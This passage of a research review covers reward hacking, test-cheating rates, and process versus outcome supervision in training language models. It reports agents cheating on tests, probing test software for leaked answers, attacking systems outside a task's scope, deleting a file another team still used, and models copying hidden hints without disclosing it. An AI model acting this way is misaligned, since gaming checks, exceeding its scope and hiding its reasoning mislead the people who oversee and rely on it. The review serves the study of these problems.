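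Some of the tests that the Qwen Team examined required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake, and others checked something unrelated to the description. A model learns little from one such mistake, but learning a mistake that recurs across many tasks improves its score. Similarly, a weather-forecasting model can learn to mistake birds for rain if the experts it learns from repeatedly do so.

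A model that can see the tests may notice when they conflict with the task description. GPT-5 could flag Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks because it could compare the two. With the tests hidden, it could not have told a faulty task from a sound one, so something else would have had to make the comparison. The Qwen Team uses a second model as a judge, which sees the description, the code and the tests. When the judge also saw the correct fix, it recognised 87% of the tasks whose tests matched their descriptions, up from 79%, though it also approved slightly more mismatched tasks. Training on the tasks the judge approved gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The judge could use the hidden information safely because it only checked the tasks and did not teach the model how to solve them.

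### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method: 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The rates for some of the 20 models, including three that InternetUA reported, are:

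| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench, where honest success was impossible. Gray Swan also counts misbehavior other than cheating on tests. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which hiding tests would not have prevented. The low rates do show that an agent can be capable and still rarely cheat on such tasks, but Gray Swan doesn't compare visible tests with hidden ones, and the figures don't show how each developer trained its models.

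Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cheating in cybersecurity tests with hidden answers, where a model has to break into a simulated system and find a secret string of characters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts to cheat in 475 runs. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for leaked answers. AISI regards its estimates as lower bounds, because the monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some cases. Models still tried to cheat when the answers were hidden, but without a comparison in which the answers were visible, it is unclear whether hiding them made attempts rarer.

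Tasks with built-in exploits may give better measurements. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. It also tests whether warnings in the prompt stop agents from using exploits that the warnings don't mention.

Agents that work in teams can learn to cheat from one another as well as from the tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. A designer who hides the tests from such a team may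 therefore also have to hide failed attempts to cheat.

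## Supervising reasoning steps when prompts and answers are hidden

In a school arithmetic problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model at DeepMind worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Because the answer is right, *outcome supervision*, which checks only the final answer, rewards the whole solution, including the nonsensical step. *Process supervision* checks each step, so it would penalise that one.

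Rewarding sound reasoning steps might therefore teach a model the intended computation where rewarding correct answers doesn't. This depends on whether the written steps reflect what the model computes. It also depends on what the writer and the judge of the steps could see, because a model writes different steps if it has seen the answer or a prompt that is later removed.

### Early comparisons of steps and outcomes

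The face-mask example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for wrong steps in the solutions whose final answers were right.

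| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, then reward for right answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitating human solutions, then reward for sound steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In every row, a reward model also helped to choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

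Rewarding only right answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, but about three times as many of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues conclude that avoiding wrong steps takes feedback on the process, or something that emulates it, and they count imitating worked solutions as process feedback. The third row suggests that imitation was mainly responsible for the lower rate of wrong steps, because rewarding right answers afterwards didn't raise it again. However, the human checks were noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

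Some of the reward models learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. Their scores matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched their own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they rewarded the model in the first row with these scores instead of answer checks, the share of right answers that contained a wrong reasoning step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that mathematics is a favourable case, since a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks a bad step can help. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may earn higher satisfaction ratings.

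Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to competition mathematics and collected about 800,000 labels for single steps in 75,000 solutions. They used the labels to train a grader, which picked the best of many attempts by a fixed model. The grader estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 82%, and lowering one step to 10% reduces the score to 8%.

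With this grader, the fixed model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The step and outcome graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large step grader in place of human labellers. Step labels produced better graders than outcome labels at every dataset size.

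Lightman and colleagues think step labels work better than outcome labels because they locate the mistake. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that something went wrong. Labelling the steps up to the first mistake also shows where it happened, which adds at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. They also argue that process supervision is safer, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Their experiment doesn't test this, since they didn't use the grader to train the model that writes the solutions.

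### Step grading in 2025 and 2026

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only outcomes, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). A program can check an answer with almost no effort, but step labels take a lot of work to produce. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) lists methods for producing them semi-automatically, and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses a compromise that labels only every kth step.

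Step rewards can also create new ways to hack the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the process reward as the sum of the scores for all the steps, and warns that such rewards are easier to hack if designers specify them badly. With one point for each sound step, a solution with twenty sound but pointless steps would outscore a complete one with five. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* likewise warns that step feedback can lead to needlessly long reasoning if nothing limits it. Lightman and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, which favors shorter solutions. If each step has a 98% probability of being correct, a five-step solution scores 90% and a twenty-step solution scores 67%.

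Step graders can nevertheless perform as well as answer checks. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a step grader without correct answers and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 38% for a model rewarded for correct answers. Training that rewarded agreement among 16 attempts, which also needs no correct answers, collapsed after 150 training steps because the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. However, step graders may be less reliable on harder problems, where designers most need them. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which several step graders generalised poorly to such problems.

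In some tasks, outcome rewards may be enough to make a model attend to the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a grader that writes out its reasoning before judging a solution, and that earns reward only for a right verdict. Let T be the grader's reasoning, S the record of which steps in the solution are right, and O whether the solution succeeds. The argument rests on an inequality of this form, where every term takes as given what the grader had computed before it began to write:

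I(T; S) ≥ I(T; O) − H(O | S)

I is mutual information, as before, and H(O | S) is how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows which steps are right. In mathematics, the steps nearly determine the outcome, so H(O | S) is small. If the reasoning carries 0.9 bits about the outcome and H(O | S) is 0.1 bits, then the reasoning must carry at least 0.8 bits about the steps. This fits what Uesato and colleagues found, although their reward models didn't write out any reasoning. If H(O | S) is also 0.9 bits, the lower bound is zero. Coding tasks with weak tests may be like this, because a program built on a bad plan can still pass.

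### Honest solutions that taught a model to hack

In 2025 Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner published an experiment in which they rewarded only honest outcomes and the model still learned to hack. They used coding exercises in which one test case was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by special-casing. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini solved the exercises under a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It hacked 28% of the time.
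2. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each exercise and kept an honest one if there was any.
3. They removed the prompt that encouraged hacking and trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 solutions they had kept, including the reasoning that came before the code.
4. They tested the trained model on new exercises of exactly the same kind.

The model hacked significantly more often after training, although every program it had learned from was honest. Training on the same solutions with the prompt left in place made it hack less.

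The researchers blame the model's written reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one of them as incorrect in 20%. In one exercise, it had to return the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that an expected output was wrong, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function. Checking the code would reveal nothing wrong, but training on the reasoning behind it also reinforces the habit of considering a hack. Most traces were less suspicious, and Azarbal judged seven in a random sample of ten to be innocent.

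The formula that Wichers and colleagues proposed for inoculation prompting fails to predict this result if it counts only hacks in the code. The training data contained none, so the formula predicts that hacking would fall. But it predicts the right direction when applied to the reasoning. If 32% of the training traces aim to pass the tests, and only 10%, say, would do so under the ordinary prompt, the formula predicts that training will make that aim more common.

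The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. Each model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt left in. One commenter suggests that a model that rarely hacks learns mainly to consider hacking, while a model that already considers it learns mainly to decide against it.

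Other commenters questioned whether the reasoning was to blame:

- *Hacks that slipped through.* A language model had judged which solutions were honest, and it could have missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that she had read many of the 146 solutions herself and removed two or three that the judge had missed. A multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge, showed the same effect.
- *Selection of exercises.* Filtering may leave mainly exercises that are hard to hack. Talking about a hack could then be the closest the model came to hacking, and training on such talk would still push it in that direction. But the researchers kept an honest solution to most exercises that had one among ten attempts, which limits this effect.
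- *Subliminal learning.* A model can pass on a trait through examples that seem unrelated to it, mainly to copies of itself. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, as this explanation predicts, but the other models showed it too.

Azarbal later wrote that suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning probably both contribute. She noted that stricter filters on the reasoning had reduced misalignment but not removed it in another team's related work. Several commenters asked for a version that trains on the code alone. If hacking still rose, something other than the reasoning would have to be the cause.

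The researchers also reported that training on honest solutions without the prompt led to nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks. Another commenter pointed out that this comparison overstates the effect, because the training on hacks kept the prompt that asked for them, which probably worked as an inoculation. The researchers don't think their procedure explains why commercial models hack, but the experiment shows that a perfect check of outcomes isn't always enough, even when training and test tasks are of the same kind.

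### Context distillation with a good prompt

Generating responses under a prompt and then training on them without it is a form of *context distillation*. Developers normally use it to build a helpful prompt into a model's weights, so that the model behaves as if it could still see the prompt. (Recontextualisation reduces hacking when the new prompt is more permissive than the old one, which is the reverse of what happened here.)

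*Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, distils safety policies into a model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how it works. A strong reasoning model receives a user's request with the relevant policies and writes out its reasoning and a response. A reward model filters the results. A second model then learns to produce the same reasoning and response from the request alone. Developers don't have to put long policies in every prompt, because the second model has learned to find the relevant policy and reason about it.

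Reasoning carries the content of a hidden prompt into the trained model. This effect caused trouble in the coding experiment, but deliberative alignment relies on it, and here the prompt's content is good. A filter that checks only responses would still have the same weakness as in that experiment. If the reasoning misreads a policy but reaches a suitable refusal, the example passes the filter and the second model learns the misreading.

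Reasoning written under a bad prompt may do less harm if the prompt stays in place during training. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write responses under an inoculation prompt, then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on those responses with the prompt included. When they tested DeepSeek with the same prompt, it was misaligned 18.4% of the time if Qwen3 had answered without reasoning, 6.3% if Qwen3 had reasoned first but they had deleted the reasoning before training, and 3.1% if they had kept it. They suggest that the reasoning acts as an extension of the inoculation prompt. But most of the improvement occurred even when DeepSeek saw no reasoning, so the answers must have differed too.

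### Rationales written with the answer in view

Designers sometimes show a model the answer while it writes training examples. In *STaR*, the self-taught reasoner of Zelikman and colleagues (2022), a model attempts a set of problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. For each problem it failed, it receives the answer as a hint and writes a *rationale*, a chain of reasoning that ends in that answer. It then trains to produce the rationale from the problem alone. On-policy self-distillation avoids this mismatch between what the model sees when writing and when training, since the student never sees the solution.

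*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on such rationales affects a model. Qwen3-8B solved 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once when given the answer and asked to reach it. The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and trained a copy of the model on each set. They repeated the experiment on programming problems, with a reference program in place of the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

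| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Olympiad problems (AIME) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 68.3 | 58.8 |

Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on solutions written without the answer in view barely changed that score, while training on solutions written with it in view lowered the score. The solutions written with the answer in view were shorter, but length doesn't explain the drop, because the model still scored 95.0% when the other solutions were cut to match. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which require little derivation, the two kinds of training gave similar results.

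Rationales written with the answer in view tended to justify it instead of deriving it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of those written without it. The trained model also learned to state an answer early, even when it wasn't shown one. It ran out of space before answering 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.4%.

Lee and colleagues also trained only on the 438 rationales that stated the answer early, and accuracy fell to 64.2%. Deleting the line where each rationale first stated the answer raised accuracy to 88.8%. Training on solutions to the same problems written without the answer gave 94.0%. The deleted line was typically about 1.4% of the text, but it accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

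Lee and colleagues also kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction:

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Reach this answer | 78.9% |
| Derive first, then state the answer | 90.7% |
| Neutral wording ("final-check") | 93.7% |
| Neutral wording ("out-of-band") | 94.3% |

Seeing the answer therefore lowered the score by only about a point, and being asked to reach it lowered the score by about fifteen more. This comparison is harsher than STaR itself, which shows the answer only on problems the model has failed. Here the model saw the answer to all 935 problems, though it could have solved every one without it. When Lee and colleagues followed STaR's rule, the score fell by 4.0 points, and leaving the failed problems out would have been better.

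The number of points lost also depends on the model, ranging from 1.2 to 29.8 across eight models. This number correlated at 0.96 with how much the visible answer increased early answers, which designers can measure before training.

An obvious remedy is to tell the writer to keep the answer to itself, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that this makes the reasoning depend more on the answer. They measured the dependence by how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token:

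average over tokens of [H(next token | x, r so far) − H(next token | x, y, r so far)]

Suppose two next tokens are equally likely without the answer, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If seeing the answer makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the token adds 0.53 bits to the total. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end removed words of the answer from the rationale but raised this measure. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person trying not to think about something, who has to keep track of it to avoid it.

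They had more success when the model first outlined abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then wrote the reasoning from the outline. Models trained on a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on rationales that concealed the answer. The work used open-ended questions, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. But the two studies agree about instructions to withhold the answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to hold the answer back until the end, which is close to "derive first", did worse than wording without such an instruction.

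### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model may also use an answer without revealing that it did so. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt as a hint. The model learned to copy the hint without disclosing this in its written reasoning, and failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hint. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* cites studies suggesting that current reasoning models may also not disclose which parts of the prompt influenced them.

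A step grader who reads only the reasoning can't detect that the model took its answer from a hint, because each step may be correct. A better test is to change the hint. If the answer changes too, the written steps didn't produce it. Oskar Pfungst used the same method on Clever Hans when he varied what the questioner knew. *A Reference-Free Score* instead tests whether a change to a pivotal step carries through to the answer. Rewarding the model for reasoning that looks clean can make the reasoning less informative, and *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* warns that training against reasoning monitors can teach the model to misbehave in hidden ways.

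### What a step grader should see

The two early studies gave their human graders different information, and neither tested the other's approach. Uesato and colleagues showed graders the full reference solution. Lightman and colleagues showed them the final answer, to help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not the solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

A grader who knows the answer may also stop judging the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who appears to evaluate steps may be judging them by the outcome. Process supervision then becomes outcome supervision with more labels. For example, someone who knows that the man uses 12 masks could easily skim past "2 days in a day".

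Uesato and colleagues give another argument for hiding outcomes from the grader, which applies to AI systems that act in the world. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a grader instead scores each action on its merits, an action earns nothing extra if it later changes the users' preferences. This works only if the scores don't depend on the action's consequences and the graders understand the task. Almost anyone can compare two computer chips by their power consumption, but judging each decision in a chip's layout takes an expert.

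Few experiments vary only what the grader sees. The closest is the Qwen Team's comparison of a judge with and without the correct fix, but that judge assessed whole coding tasks, not steps of reasoning. *ScalePRM* shows that a step grader can be useful without correct answers, but it didn't compare its grader with one that had them. Some steps can be checked without the correct answer. For questions about financial reports, *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses a checker that verifies the arithmetic and the source of each citation without access to the answer.

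Designers could also have graders judge the steps before seeing the answer. If the answer is right but a step was marked wrong, the solution may be like the one about face masks, or the grader may have made a mistake. If the answer is wrong but no step was marked wrong, the grader missed something.

The grader also needs a prompt to judge each step against, and for training data this should be the prompt that the trained model will see. A grader who saw an instruction to pass the tests at any cost might excuse a trace that planned to do so, because the model was following the instruction, even though the trained model will not have it. Similarly, a rationale that states the answer in its second line looks reasonable to a grader who knows that the writer had the answer, even though it would look baseless to someone who had only the problem.
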